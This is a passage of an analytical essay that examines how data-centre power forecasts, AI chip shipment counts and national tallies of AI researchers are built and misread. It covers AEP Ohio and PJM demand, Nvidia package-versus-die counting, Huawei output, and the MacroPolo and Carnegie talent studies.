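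Requests for grid power shrink when filing them costs money. The best-documented case is AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, which had so many requests that it stopped accepting new ones. According to *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026), 50 customers wanted 30 GW in the summer of 2025, about three times New York City's peak demand. Ohio then adopted rules that include study fees of up to $100,000, and AEP Ohio introduced a large-load tariff, which sets separate prices and conditions for very large customers. Requests fell 57%, to 13 GW. GlobeSt reports that AEP Ohio's requests fell by nearly 30%, which does not match those totals.

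The fee alone is unlikely to explain the drop. For a 500 MW project, $100,000 comes to 20 cents per kilowatt, a trivial part of the cost of a data centre. The tariff's minimum charge matters much more, because customers must pay for at least 85% of the demand they sign up for, whether or not they use it. A customer that reserves 1,000 MW and draws 500 MW still pays for 850 MW, so a developer with three requests for one campus would have to pay for power at sites it never built.

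The Ohio Manufacturers' Association says that even the lower forecast of 13 GW is at least 3.3 GW too high, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. The association argues that AEP Ohio treats the 85% minimum as guaranteed demand. But a minimum bill guarantees revenue and does not ensure that the customer will use the electricity. Manufacturers share the cost of the grid, so they gain from a lower forecast, just as the utility may gain from a higher one.

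Other companies have made similar cuts. Exelon, a utility group based in Chicago, cut its estimate of highly probable data centre demand by about 40%, to 11 GW, after it began requiring more collateral. In California, PG&E removed about 25 proposed data centres from its queue. An official in the Pennsylvania governor's office told Reuters that only 20 of the more than 100 data centres proposed in the state have applied for the permits they need.

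### Forecasts against peaks

Forecast demand can raise electricity bills before the data centres behind it are built. PJM Interconnection runs the largest US grid, which covers 13 states including Virginia and Ohio. It holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in future years, and the more demand it forecasts, the more capacity it has to buy. Monitoring Analytics, the firm that monitors PJM's markets, attributes a $29.4 billion increase in capacity costs over roughly four auctions to data centre growth. This sum covers both existing and forecast data centres, so speculative requests account for only part of it. *Watchdogs Sound Alarm* (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, 2025) quotes Joe Bowring, who heads the firm, as saying that "nobody really knows" how much of the projected demand is speculative or double-counted.

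PJM's history shows how long a plausible growth forecast can stay wrong. Its 2006 record for peak demand stood until 2 July 2026, when demand reached an estimated 168 GW during a heat wave, according to S&P Global. A planner who had assumed growth of just 1% a year from the 2006 record would have expected a 2026 peak about a fifth higher. But planners who assumed that demand would stay flat because it had been flat for so long would also have been wrong by then, because their forecasts would have been too low.

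Wilson, Meyer and colleagues at Grid Strategies compared nationwide forecasts by utilities and market analysts. The utilities forecast about 90 GW of new data centre demand by 2030, and the analysts about 65 GW. The utilities' forecasts also implied a load factor of 96%, well above Dominion Virginia's 82%. These two differences compound when an analyst converts power into energy. At a load factor of 96%, 90 GW would use about 757 TWh a year, whereas 65 GW at 82% would use 467 TWh. The energy estimate is therefore 62% higher, although the power forecast is only 38% higher.

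The analysts may be wrong. They have also raised their forecasts repeatedly, and the utilities have direct contact with the customers. The number of AI chips that manufacturers can deliver provides a separate check, because it limits how much power AI data centres can use.

### Why a small share in use proves little

The realisation rate of a queue is the share of the power due by today that is running. Suppose a queue holds 100 GW, 10 GW of it was due by today, and 4 GW of that is running. The realisation rate is 40%, although only 4% of the queue is in use. In Texas, the 5.9 GW in use is 1.3% of the 445.8 GW queue, but this does not show that developers build only 1.3% of what they request, because most of the requests are recent and many are for dates as late as 2033.

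New requests also lower the share, even when no project has failed. The same 5.9 GW would be 12% of the 48 GW that companies had requested in 2023 and 1.2% of the 474 GW in August 2026. Even successful projects use little of their requested power at first, because data centres fill up over several years. The 5.9 GW is metered consumption, while the rest of the queue is counted at the maximum that developers requested, which a finished site may never draw. A fair test would take all the requests due by a certain date, including cancelled ones, and compare the power requested for that date with the meter readings. ERCOT proposed this kind of calculation in May.

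Demand that survives the filters is still very large. According to S&P Global, American Electric Power (AEP), the parent company of AEP Ohio, had customer commitments for 24 GW by 2030 and a raw queue of 190 GW, which is five times the size of its present system. That puts the present system at about 38 GW. The commitments are only 13% of the queue, but they alone would increase the system by more than 60%, so AEP would have to build even if the other 166 GW were speculative.

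Actual demand in Texas is also growing. Average hourly load in the week ending 22 August 2026 was a record 74.5 GW, 10% above the highest week in the summer of 2025, according to the EIA. Heat contributed, and data centres cannot account for all of the growth. July's peak was 9.4 GW higher than a year earlier, but in March all the large sites that ERCOT had approved, old and new, together drew at most 3.8 GW at any one time.

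Forecasts that are too low also cause problems. If planners discard real requests along with the duplicates, data centres may arrive before the power plants and lines they need, which often take longer to build. Electricity can be expensive when supply is tight. During the July heat wave, day-ahead wholesale power for the busiest hours at PJM's western hub cost $479 per megawatt-hour. PJM spokesman Jeff Shields told Reuters that "the load is showing up" faster than new generation.

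## Counting AI chips and testing power forecasts against the count

To test a power forecast against chip output, an analyst needs to know how many chips manufacturers deliver each year, how much power each chip draws, including its share of the power used by the server and the building, and what share of the chips goes to the country the forecast covers. Even the number of chips is hard to establish, because people use "GPU" for two different objects.

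### Packages, dies and H100 equivalents

A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer. A package is the finished part that goes into a server, and it can hold more than one die. Nvidia put one processor die in each package of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and two in each package of the next generation, Blackwell.

According to Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2025 that the four largest US cloud companies had bought 1.3 million Hopper GPUs in 2024 and had already bought 1.8 million Blackwell packages, which contain 3.6 million dies. Purchases rose by 38% if counted in packages and by 177% if counted in dies. Zuhair (2025), in *NVIDIA Has Sold Over Three Million Blackwell AI GPUs This Year*, reported 3.6 million "units" and a nearly threefold gain over Hopper. That comparison treats half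 a Blackwell package as equal to a whole Hopper package.

Zuhair also wrote that Nvidia had shipped these chips, but the company's revenue was far too low for that. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia earned $11 billion from Blackwell in the quarter that ended in January 2025, enough for about 300,000 packages at $33,000 to $42,000 each. Shipping the other 1.5 million in the seven weeks before Huang's speech would have brought in at least $49 billion. Nvidia's revenue from computing products in the whole next quarter was about $35 billion, so most of the 1.8 million must have been orders that had not yet shipped.

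Later in 2025 Huang said that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October. Epoch AI points out that the 6 million are dies, and each Blackwell package contains two, so Nvidia had sold 3 million Blackwell packages. Blackwell sales were therefore 25% lower than Hopper sales in packages, although Huang's figures make them look 50% higher.

SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Nvidia would start counting dies instead of packages with its next generation, Rubin. Nvidia planned to call the first Rubin cabinet NVL144, although it would hold 72 packages, the same number as the Blackwell NVL72 cabinet. But in November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had shipped "Vera Rubin NVL72". Anyone who multiplies a 2025 forecast of NVL144 cabinets by the number in the name will count 144 chips per cabinet, twice the 72 in the 2026 name.

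Announcements often don't specify whether they count GPU packages or dies. CIO Dive reports that Amazon's cloud business will deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs. That is roughly one quarter of Nvidia's current output if they are packages, or one eighth if they are dies.

Analysts often convert different companies' chips to H100 equivalents to compare them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates this by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. For the last quarter of 2025, Epoch AI lists about $47.5 billion of spending on the two main Blackwell versions. At the middle of its price ranges, this buys about 1.2 million packages, containing 2.3 million dies. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Nvidia's shipments in the same quarter as 2.96 million H100 equivalents. Three articles could therefore report the same output as 1.2, 2.3 or 3.0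 million chips.

H100 equivalents measure rated peak computing speed, which makes them a poor basis for power estimates. A Blackwell package is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 by this measure. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 W, so 2.5 of them would draw 1,750 W, but it rates the Blackwell package at 1,200 to 1,400 W. Multiplying Blackwell's H100 equivalents by the H100's power therefore overstates the load by 25% to 45%.

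A power figure also depends on whether it covers only the chips or the whole data centre. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that all these chips together need over 10 GW. Epoch AI's power figures cover only the chips' rated maximum, and it estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much. If the 10 GW is also for the chips alone, the data centres would need more than 20 GW.

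### From revenue to units

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter but rarely its unit sales. To estimate units, Epoch AI starts with data centre revenue and subtracts networking equipment, such as the switches that connect chips, and another 1–5% for software and cloud services. It splits the rest among chip models based on what executives tell investors, then divides each model's revenue by an average price.

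In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia's data centre revenue was $51.2 billion, with $43.0 billion from computing and $8.2 billion from networking, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. Removing software and cloud services from the computing revenue leaves $40.9 to $42.6 billion. Epoch AI's price ranges for Blackwell run from $33,000 to $49,000 per package, depending on the version, so Nvidia would have sold 0.8 to 1.3 million packages if it had sold only Blackwell. Dividing the full $51.2 billion by the $30,000 to $40,000 that Huang quoted for a single Blackwell chip would give 1.3 to 1.7 million, a third to a half more.

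Huang's totals can be used to check Epoch AI's model. The model gives 2.54 million Blackwell packages through October 2025, about 15% below Huang's 3 million. For Hopper it gives 4.3 million, close to his 4 million, but Epoch AI had raised its Hopper prices partly to fit his statement, so this agreement is not independent evidence for the model. Huang also said that Hopper had brought in $100 billion, which works out to $25,000 per chip. Epoch AI estimates Hopper revenue at $126 billion, which would mean 5 million chips at that price.

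Errors can be much larger for companies that disclose less. Epoch AI used satellite images, company statements and analysts' reports to estimate that 2.5 million of Amazon's own AI chip, Trainium2, existed at the end of 2025. In February 2026 Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", so the estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure. Even that figure is ambiguous, because "landed" could mean delivered or already running.

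Epoch AI publishes 90% confidence intervals, most of which span about a factor of two, but its data table also lists unrounded central values. For the first quarter of 2022, it lists 147,645 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, with a range of about 113,000 to 191,000. Anyone who copies only the central value passes on six digits of an estimate that is uncertain from the second digit on. The estimates also change when Epoch AI changes its estimation model. It found that a bug had made its code use higher prices than intended for 2024 and 2025, which lowered its unit counts.

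The calculation is harder for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion, but it now divides this revenue by type of customer (Fortune, 2026), so the table below uses computing's share from earlier years. According to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026), the new Rubin systems brought in $20 billion. Nvidia gave no shipment count or average price for them, as *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) notes. The Rubin price in the table is therefore a guessed range, from the lowest price of the latest Blackwell version to twice its highest.

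| Step | Fewest chips | Most chips |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre revenue | $107.6 billion | $107.6 billion |
| Share from computing | 80% | 85% |
| Share of computing revenue from hardware | 95% | 99% |
| Hardware revenue | $81.8 billion | $90.5 billion |
| Of which Rubin | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Price per Rubin package (guess) | $98,000 | $38,000 |
| Price per Blackwell package | $49,000 | $38,000 |
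| Packages sold | 1.5 million | 2.4 million |

Counted in dies, the range is 2.9 to 4.8 million. The number of packages was about 1.8 times that of a year earlier. This growth is less uncertain than the total, because an error in the Blackwell price would affect both years similarly.

Analysts can misjudge the mix of chips that will ship as well as the total. JP Morgan predicted that Nvidia would ship 5.7 million Rubin and 1.8 million Blackwell GPUs in 2026, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA expected to ship 5.2M Blackwell GPUs in 2025* (2025). By April 2026 TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, expected Rubin to make up only 22% of Nvidia's high-end shipments and Blackwell over 70%. The bank's total of 7.5 million still looks reasonable, since applying the table's ratios to Nvidia's reported and forecast revenue for the fiscal year gives roughly 5 to 9 million packages. But anyone who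 used the bank's mix to forecast power would have assumed too many Rubin GPUs, which draw more power than Blackwell.

### Huawei's output

Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, does not publish how many it makes. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. Epoch AI lists much higher estimates from independent analysts, 805,000 from SemiAnalysis and 700,000 from the investment firm Bernstein. Bloomberg reported about 300,000 of the newer 910C model alone. Epoch AI's own best estimate is 800,000, of which 600,000 are 910Cs.

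Epoch AI suggests that the official figure may cover only chips made entirely within China. Until the United States tightened its export controls, Huawei imported processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, as well as memory. With a stock of imported parts, Huawei could deliver far more chips than Chinese factories could make from scratch. If the official figure leaves those chips out, 200,000 might be a fair estimate of domestic capacity but far too low as a count of the chips Chinese companies received.

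The difference between packages and dies matters here as well. Each 910C package combines two dies, so 600,000 packages contain 1.2 million dies. A factory limit of 200,000 dies would allow only 100,000 910Cs.

Later figures weakly support the higher delivery estimates. Voronoi's chart shows 132,000 H100 equivalents for Huawei in the last quarter of 2025. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, that is about 170,000 910Cs, almost Kessler's limit for the whole year. But the chart uses Epoch AI's definition of the unit and probably its data, so it should not count as an independent source.

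Better evidence is available for Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer. Its annual report states that it made 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436. The sales figure includes small chips for devices outside data centres. Epoch AI estimates from revenue and prices that there were about 7,000 of these, which leaves about 110,000 data centre chips.

The dispute matters a lot for judging China's own industry but very little for world power demand. Epoch AI equates the 800,000 Huawei chips it counts with about 530,000 H100s, roughly 5% of the computing capacity that the major chip designers sold in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs records and domestic production that about 10% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in China.

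### DeepSeek's 50,000 chips

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company whose low reported training costs unsettled technology investors in January 2025. That month Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100 chips. US export rules barred sales of the H100 to China, so his remark implied that DeepSeek had evaded the rules.

The number had circulated since at least November 2024, when Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis posted that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Hopper GPUs. Hopper also includes the H800 and H20, slower versions that Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules. A week after Wang's interview, SemiAnalysis estimated in a longer account that DeepSeek had around 10,000 H800s, around 10,000 H100s and orders for many more H20s. SemiAnalysis also reported that DeepSeek shared the chips with the hedge fund that had founded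 it.

By the specifications Epoch AI quotes, an H20 does only about 15% as many operations per second as an H100. If the remaining 30,000 chips were all H20s, the whole stock would equal about 24,500 H100s, half of what Wang's version implied. Only the H100s would then point to evasion of export controls. Most of the stock could have been bought legally, because Nvidia could sell the H800 to China until October 2023 and the H20 from early 2024 until April 2025.

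DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model gives chip use only for the final training run, which took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. It explicitly leaves out earlier research and experiments. A company with 50,000 chips could use 2,048 of them for one run, so the report neither confirms nor refutes the larger figure. That figure traces back to SemiAnalysis, which published no document that outsiders could check. Its estimate is plausible, but the version with 50,000 H100s has no support beyond Wang's remark.

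### The London Economics test

In *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (July 2025), the consultancy London Economics International compared forecasts of data centre power with chip supply and concluded that chip makers could not supply enough chips for the forecasts to come true. Its client was the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposes new gas plants and pipelines, projects that utilities justify partly with data centre forecasts. The client has as clear an interest in a low forecast as the utilities have in a high one. The consultancy published its inputs, so anyone can check the calculation.

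1. It added up forecasts from grid operators and utilities that cover 77% of the US power market, using the lowest case wherever there were several. Data centre demand rises from just under 9 GW in 2024 to 65 GW in 2030, an increase of 57 GW, or about 9.5 GW a year.
2. It estimated the power that a data centre needs for each AI chip, including storage, networking and cooling. The result is a little over 1,500 W in 2025 and rises by about 3% a year to more than 1,750 W in 2030.
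3. Dividing the growth in demand by the power per chip gives an average of 5.8 million chips a year, or about 35 million over six years.
4. It took the 3.85 million data centre chips that manufacturers shipped in 2023 and applied growth rates of 19% for 2024, 11% for 2025, 10% a year for 2026 to 2028 and 7.6% after that. Output reaches 7.9 million in 2030 and totals about 39 million from 2025 to 2030.

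Thirty-five million is 90% of 39 million. London Economics International considered this share unrealistic because the United States accounted for less than half of the world's demand. Its press release, *LEI finds headline US data center energy demand could not be supported* (2025), gives the 90% figure and describes the supply growth as optimistic, but omits the growth rates, on which the whole result depends.

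Those rates were far too low. The consultancy's assumptions imply a world output of about 5.6 million chips in 2026, or 1.4 million a quarter. Nvidia alone sold 1.5 to 2.4 million packages in the quarter to October 2026. Broadcom, Google's partner, shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's own AI chips in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI. Dies are the closer comparison because the consultancy held the silicon area of each chip constant. Nvidia's 2.9 to 4.8 million dies are two to three times the assumed quarterly world output.

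The consultancy took its growth rates from forecasts for the whole semiconductor industry, which also makes chips for phones and cars. AI chips are a small part of that industry and have grown much faster. General manufacturing capacity was also the wrong limit on AI chip output. A March 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that advanced packaging and memory, not the supply of processor dies, had held back output in 2025.

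The starting point was probably too high, which offset part of the error. Of the 3.85 million chips counted for 2023, 3.76 million came from Nvidia, whose computing revenue over roughly that year was $38.9 billion. That is about $10,300 per chip, the bottom of Epoch AI's price range for the A100, when the H100 sold for around $30,000. The count must therefore include many cheaper chips that draw less power.

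Power per chip also rose faster than 3% a year, because Nvidia began to put two dies in a package. Epoch AI's rule is that a site draws about twice its chips' rated power, which works out to 2,400 to 2,800 W per Blackwell package. The packages Nvidia sold in the October 2026 quarter would then draw 3.5 to 6.7 GW, and a year's worth sold at the same pace would draw 14 to 27 GW. The consultancy's assumptions for 2026 imply 8.7 GW for all manufacturers' chips combined.

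The US share was higher as well. The consultancy based its "less than half" on data centre capacity and on Nvidia's sales by country, which Nvidia records by the customer's billing address. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States. (This is easy to confuse with another figure. Epoch AI also finds that five US companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, but some of their data centres are abroad.)

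At 72%, Nvidia's chips alone would allow US demand to grow by 10 to 19 GW a year, so the 9.5 GW a year that the consultancy found impossible is possible by the consultancy's own test. Some new chips replace old ones and few run at full power all the time, so load will grow by less than this. The consultancy's other evidence that forecasts are too high, such as duplicate requests to several utilities, does not depend on the chip count.

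The same test applies to the newer forecasts. Other manufacturers supplied about a third of the computing capacity that the large chip designers shipped in late 2025. If they account for a third of the power too, the US total is about 15 to 29 GW a year. Even if output stops growing, that adds up to 77 to 147 GW from 2026 to 2030. Grid Strategies reported that utilities expected 90 GW of new data centre demand by 2030, while market analysts expected 65 GW. Chip supply is sufficient for 65 GW and probably for 90 GW, so it can't be used to determine which forecast is closer.

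The test is more useful against the Texas forecast of April 2026, which included more than 235 GW of data centres in 2032. Six years of chip output at the current pace would be enough for 93 to 176 GW across the entire country. For the forecast to come true, output would have to keep growing and Texas would have to receive a very large share of it. Output probably will grow. In its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia forecast revenue growth of about 70% for its next fiscal year and said supply was limiting its outlook. But part of any rise in revenue may come from higher prices, and the other 49 states will also receive chips.

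Growth rates for computing capacity can't replace a chip count when testing a power forecast. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Much of that growth comes from faster chips, which do more work per watt, so applying the same rate to gigawatts would greatly overstate the growth in power demand.

### De Vries's 1.5 million servers

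Alex de Vries, whose 2023 commentary also spread the figure of 3 Wh per query, used chip supply to predict power demand. He expected new packaging factories at TSMC to let Nvidia deliver 1.5 million AI servers a year by 2027. He multiplied this by the rated power of an Nvidia server (6.5 kW for the older model, 10.2 kW for the newer one) and by the 8,760 hours in a year to get 85 to 134 TWh a year.

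Assuming that every server runs at its rated power all year gives an upper bound. The Berkeley team's assumptions imply that average power is about 40% of the rating for servers that answer requests and 60% for those that train models. At these averages, the same 1.5 million servers would use 34 to 80 TWh. De Vries's figure also leaves out cooling, which would raise it.

De Vries's estimate of supply, however, has proved reasonable or even low. Each server holds eight chips, so 1.5 million servers hold 12 million. Nvidia's sales in the October 2026 quarter correspond to 6 to 10 million packages a year, or 12 to 19 million dies. The 1.5 million servers would draw 10 to 15 GW, and a year of Nvidia's sales at that pace would draw 14 to 27 GW, although the second range includes the buildings' overhead. Nvidia has thus reached or passed the hardware volume he expected for 2027, about a year early.

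The 85 to 134 TWh covers only the servers delivered in one year, but readers can easily mistake it for a forecast of AI's total electricity use in 2027. A total would also have to include every server from earlier years that is still running. The IEA's figures imply that AI-focused data centres already used about 150 TWh in 2025, including cooling, which is more than the top of de Vries's range for 2027.

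## Counting AI researchers

A count of AI researchers by country depends on who qualifies as a researcher and how each person is assigned to a country. Kaiming He's career shows how much the second choice can matter. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), he earned his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and his doctorate in Hong Kong. He then joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, where he and his colleagues wrote a paper that *Nature* found to be the most cited of this century. He now has tenure at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a second post at Google DeepMind. He counts as Chinese by birth or first degree but as American by workplace. Even his years in Beijing are ambiguous, because the laboratory was in China but Microsoft is based in the United States.

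The article also presents Fei-Fei Li, a co-founder of World Labs, as an example of Chinese talent. Li grew up in Sichuan but earned her undergraduate degree at Princeton, so the study behind the article would count her as American.

Definitions of a researcher vary just as widely. Analysts count authors at selective conferences, everyone in a publication database, people with certain degrees, people with certain job titles, or people whose online profiles mention AI. Counts of bachelor's degrees put China ahead, with about 1.7 million awarded in science and engineering in 2020, against 500,000 in the United States. But Zwetsloot found in *China's Approach to Tech Talent Competition* that China was still producing fewer doctorates in those fields than the United States or Europe.

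### "50% of the world's AI researchers"

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued against US limits on chip exports in 2025 by saying that "50% of the world's AI researchers are Chinese" and that the limits would not hold them back, according to Dao Insights' *50% AI researchers are Chinese*. Nvidia wanted to keep selling chips to China and stood to gain if the argument succeeded. After Huang spoke in Beijing, a Malaysian newspaper ran the headline *China home to 50% of world's AI researchers*. In October, Fortune (2025) also reported that he said about half of the world's AI researchers are in China.

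The likely origin is a study of a much smaller group. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, studied authors at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes the method in a footnote; Sheehan had worked on the original study. For the 2019 edition, the team drew 175 of the conference's 1,428 papers at random and looked up their 675 authors on LinkedIn and personal websites. It recorded each author's undergraduate institution, graduate school and workplace, and used the country of the first degree as a proxy for country of origin.

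By that measure, 29% of the authors came from China in 2019. The share was 47% at the 2022 conference, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). The increase is too large to be due to chance, although the random error on the 2019 figure is at least 3 percentage points either way, and probably more because co-authors often come from the same country.

The claim changed in stages after that:

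- MacroPolo described the authors as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers.
- In March 2024 The New York Times reported that China was producing "almost half the world's top AI researchers", in a story reprinted as WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*.
- Huang's version left out "top" and turned the place of a first degree into "Chinese".
- The newspaper headline and Fortune's report turned "Chinese" into "in China".

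MacroPolo's "top 20%" is a loose label. NeurIPS accepted 21.6% of submitted papers in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022, but the people who submit there are already a select group, and nobody knows what share of all AI researchers they make up. The group is also small. MacroPolo (2019) estimated from its conference data that there were 2,788 China-educated AI researchers, give or take 10%.

A narrower definition of "top" gives a lower share. Two months earlier, MacroPolo (2019) had found that Chinese-born researchers did about 9% of the most elite work at the 2018 conference and about 25% of the work in a wider tier.

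Another newspaper changed the finding in the opposite direction. Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition* cites The New York Times as saying that most AI talent still graduates from US undergraduate programmes, but the Times had put the US share at about 18%. The Korean paper may have confused undergraduate with graduate study.

### The same authors by workplace

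MacroPolo also recorded where the authors worked, which gave a very different ranking. In 2019, 59% worked at US institutions and 11% at Chinese ones. In 2022 the shares were 42% and 28%, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. These were still the latest figures in the series when Huang claimed in 2025 that "half of them are in China", nearly double the share that the study supported.

The distinction also matters for Huang's argument because export controls limit the chips that organisations in China can buy, but not those available to a Chinese-born researcher at a company in California. Among top-tier researchers at US institutions in 2022, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the US.

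China has since overtaken the United States in where researchers work as well. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued its series for Carnegie China with *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026). They found that 41% of the NeurIPS 2025 authors in their sample worked in China and 34% in the United States. In March 2026, The Economist had applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of papers from the same conference and found 37% of authors in Chinese organisations and 32% in American ones.

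| Conference and source | Sample | First degree: China | First degree: US | Workplace: China | Workplace: US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, MacroPolo | 675 authors of 175 papers | 29% | 20% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022, MacroPolo | Random sample | 47% | 18% | 28% | 42% |
| 2025, The Economist | Almost 4,000 authors of 600 papers | 51% | 12% | 37% | 32% |
| 2025, Carnegie Endowment | More than 10,000 of 25,677 authors | 57% | 13% | 41% | 34% |

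The two 2025 studies differ by six points on the share of researchers with Chinese first degrees, probably because they sampled researchers differently. Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that Ma and Yang took their data from OpenReview, where researchers submit papers to NeurIPS and enter their own career histories. Ma and Yang processed the histories with AI coding tools, checked the results by hand and obtained full careers for about 40% of the authors. If researchers from some countries complete their profiles more often than others, even a large sample is unrepresentative. The Economist's sample is smaller but random.

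Carnegie also gives workplace shares for 2022 of 46% in the United States and 27% in China, which differ from those Sheehan and Zhuang quote. By Carnegie's figures, the balance moved 26 points towards China in three years, compared with 21 by the older ones. The reason for the difference is unclear, but some counts may go by where the researcher is and others by where the employer has its headquarters. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) uses headquarters in one chart and location in the next.

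Carnegie's migration figures are easy to mistake for one year's movement. Carnegie reports that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers "in 2025" and China a net loss of 1,729. But of the 10,280 people in the sample, 34% work in the United States and 13% took their first degree there, a difference of about 2,160 people. The reported gain therefore appears to be everyone in the sample who had ever moved to the United States minus everyone who had ever left, and some of them may have moved decades ago.

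Media coverage contains similar errors. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* states that half of the 2025 presenters "began their careers in China", a phrase The Economist also uses. But the data show where presenters earned their first degree, and many people leave before their first job. The headline also suggests that China has only just passed Britain, although China already ranked second to the United States in 2019 by where researchers work.

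Several articles can again come from one study. 凤凰网 reports that 69% of China-educated authors now work in China, up from 57% in 2022, a finding it took from *Nature*, which took it from Carnegie. 凤凰网 also cites *The Economist*'s figures as an independent analysis. The sampling was independent, but both studies used the same conference and definition of origin, so any bias in those affects both.

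Readers looking for MacroPolo's original tracker may now find a different version with apparently wrong figures. When MacroPolo closed, it announced that its website was an archive and would publish nothing new. In June 2026, however, an archive address carried a "Version 3.0" of *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, which puts the share of China-educated researchers who stay in China at 11%. MacroPolo's figure for 2019 was 34%. The 11% matches the 2019 share of all authors who worked in China, and the page's 59% for US institutions also matches the 2019 figure. Whoever wrote the page seems to have reused old percentages as shares of different groups.

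### Who is missing from conference counts

NeurIPS authors may not represent the field. The Economist says the conference could overstate China's share because Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and because China's open-source culture may encourage companies to publish. Many of America's leading researchers work in laboratories that keep their research secret, so these researchers don't appear in conference counts.

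Staff lists from individual companies cover some AI researchers, but the results vary widely. Half of the people on a leaked list for Meta's superintelligence laboratory were described as "from China". The Economist looked up 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. That list includes marketing, design and leadership staff, so the share among researchers alone could be higher or lower. The Hoover Institution traced the affiliations of the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers and found that more than half had never had one outside China.

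Sheehan and Zhuang tracked the 100 authors from the 2019 sample who had a Chinese first degree and were working or studying at US institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three had moved elsewhere. This is consistent with the growth in China's share, because most researchers who had already settled in the United States stayed, while more of the younger ones never left China. Carnegie's data fit this explanation, since 69% of the China-educated authors work in China, and these authors account for 39 of the 41 percentage points in China's workplace share.

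### From 1,000 researchers to 300,000

A count from a publication database includes far more people than a conference sample. Digital Science, a research technology company, put the number of active AI researchers in China at 30,000, according to Ellis (2025), *New report shows China dominates in AI research*. By November 2026 the company's figures were 51,000 for China and 14,000 for the United States, according to 凤凰网. A change of definition could explain much of China's 70% rise in 16 months, though a real rise of that size is possible. The Economist reports that 47% of China's researchers in the company's data are students, compared with about 30% in the West. Leaving out 47% of the 51,000 gives about 27,000, close to the earlier figure.

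Whether students are counted also affects the comparison between countries. China has 3.6 times as many researchers as the United States if students count, and about 2.8 times as many if they do not. Relative to population, the United States has more. With students counted, China's 51,000 researchers come to about 36 per million people, and the 14,000 in the United States come to about 41.

Worldwide totals published in 2017 varied even more. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, estimated the global pool at 300,000 people. According to an article from The Verge that Slashdot quotes, this comprised 200,000 people working in various industries and 100,000 students. The Canadian start-up Element AI estimated that fewer than 10,000 people had the expertise to create machine learning systems. IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018) notes that the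 media and recruiters widely cited Element AI's figure, although it was unclear how the company had arrived at it. Tencent also gave little detail about its method.

The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because someone can work in the AI industry without being able to build a new system. Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that, in the same report, Tencent thought fewer than 1,000 people could steer the direction of AI research. A journalist could therefore cite either 300,000 or fewer than 1,000 from one document, depending on what they meant by "AI talent".

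Descriptions of the group also changed as the numbers spread. The Verge reports that, according to "one independent AI lab", only 10,000 people had the skills to lead serious new AI projects. If the lab was Element AI, as the figure suggests, the description had changed from people able to create systems to people able to lead projects. IndustryWeek gives Tencent's estimate as 200,000 to 300,000. The lower figure may exclude students and the higher one include them, although together they look like a range of uncertainty.

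### Engineers in 2005 and visas in 2020

A comparison of engineers had already shown that mismatched definitions can mislead policymakers. In 2005 American politicians and journalists often repeated that China produced 600,000 engineers a year and the United States 70,000. The American figure was roughly the number of bachelor's degrees in engineering. The Chinese figure also included computer science and information technology, as well as shorter courses of two or three years.

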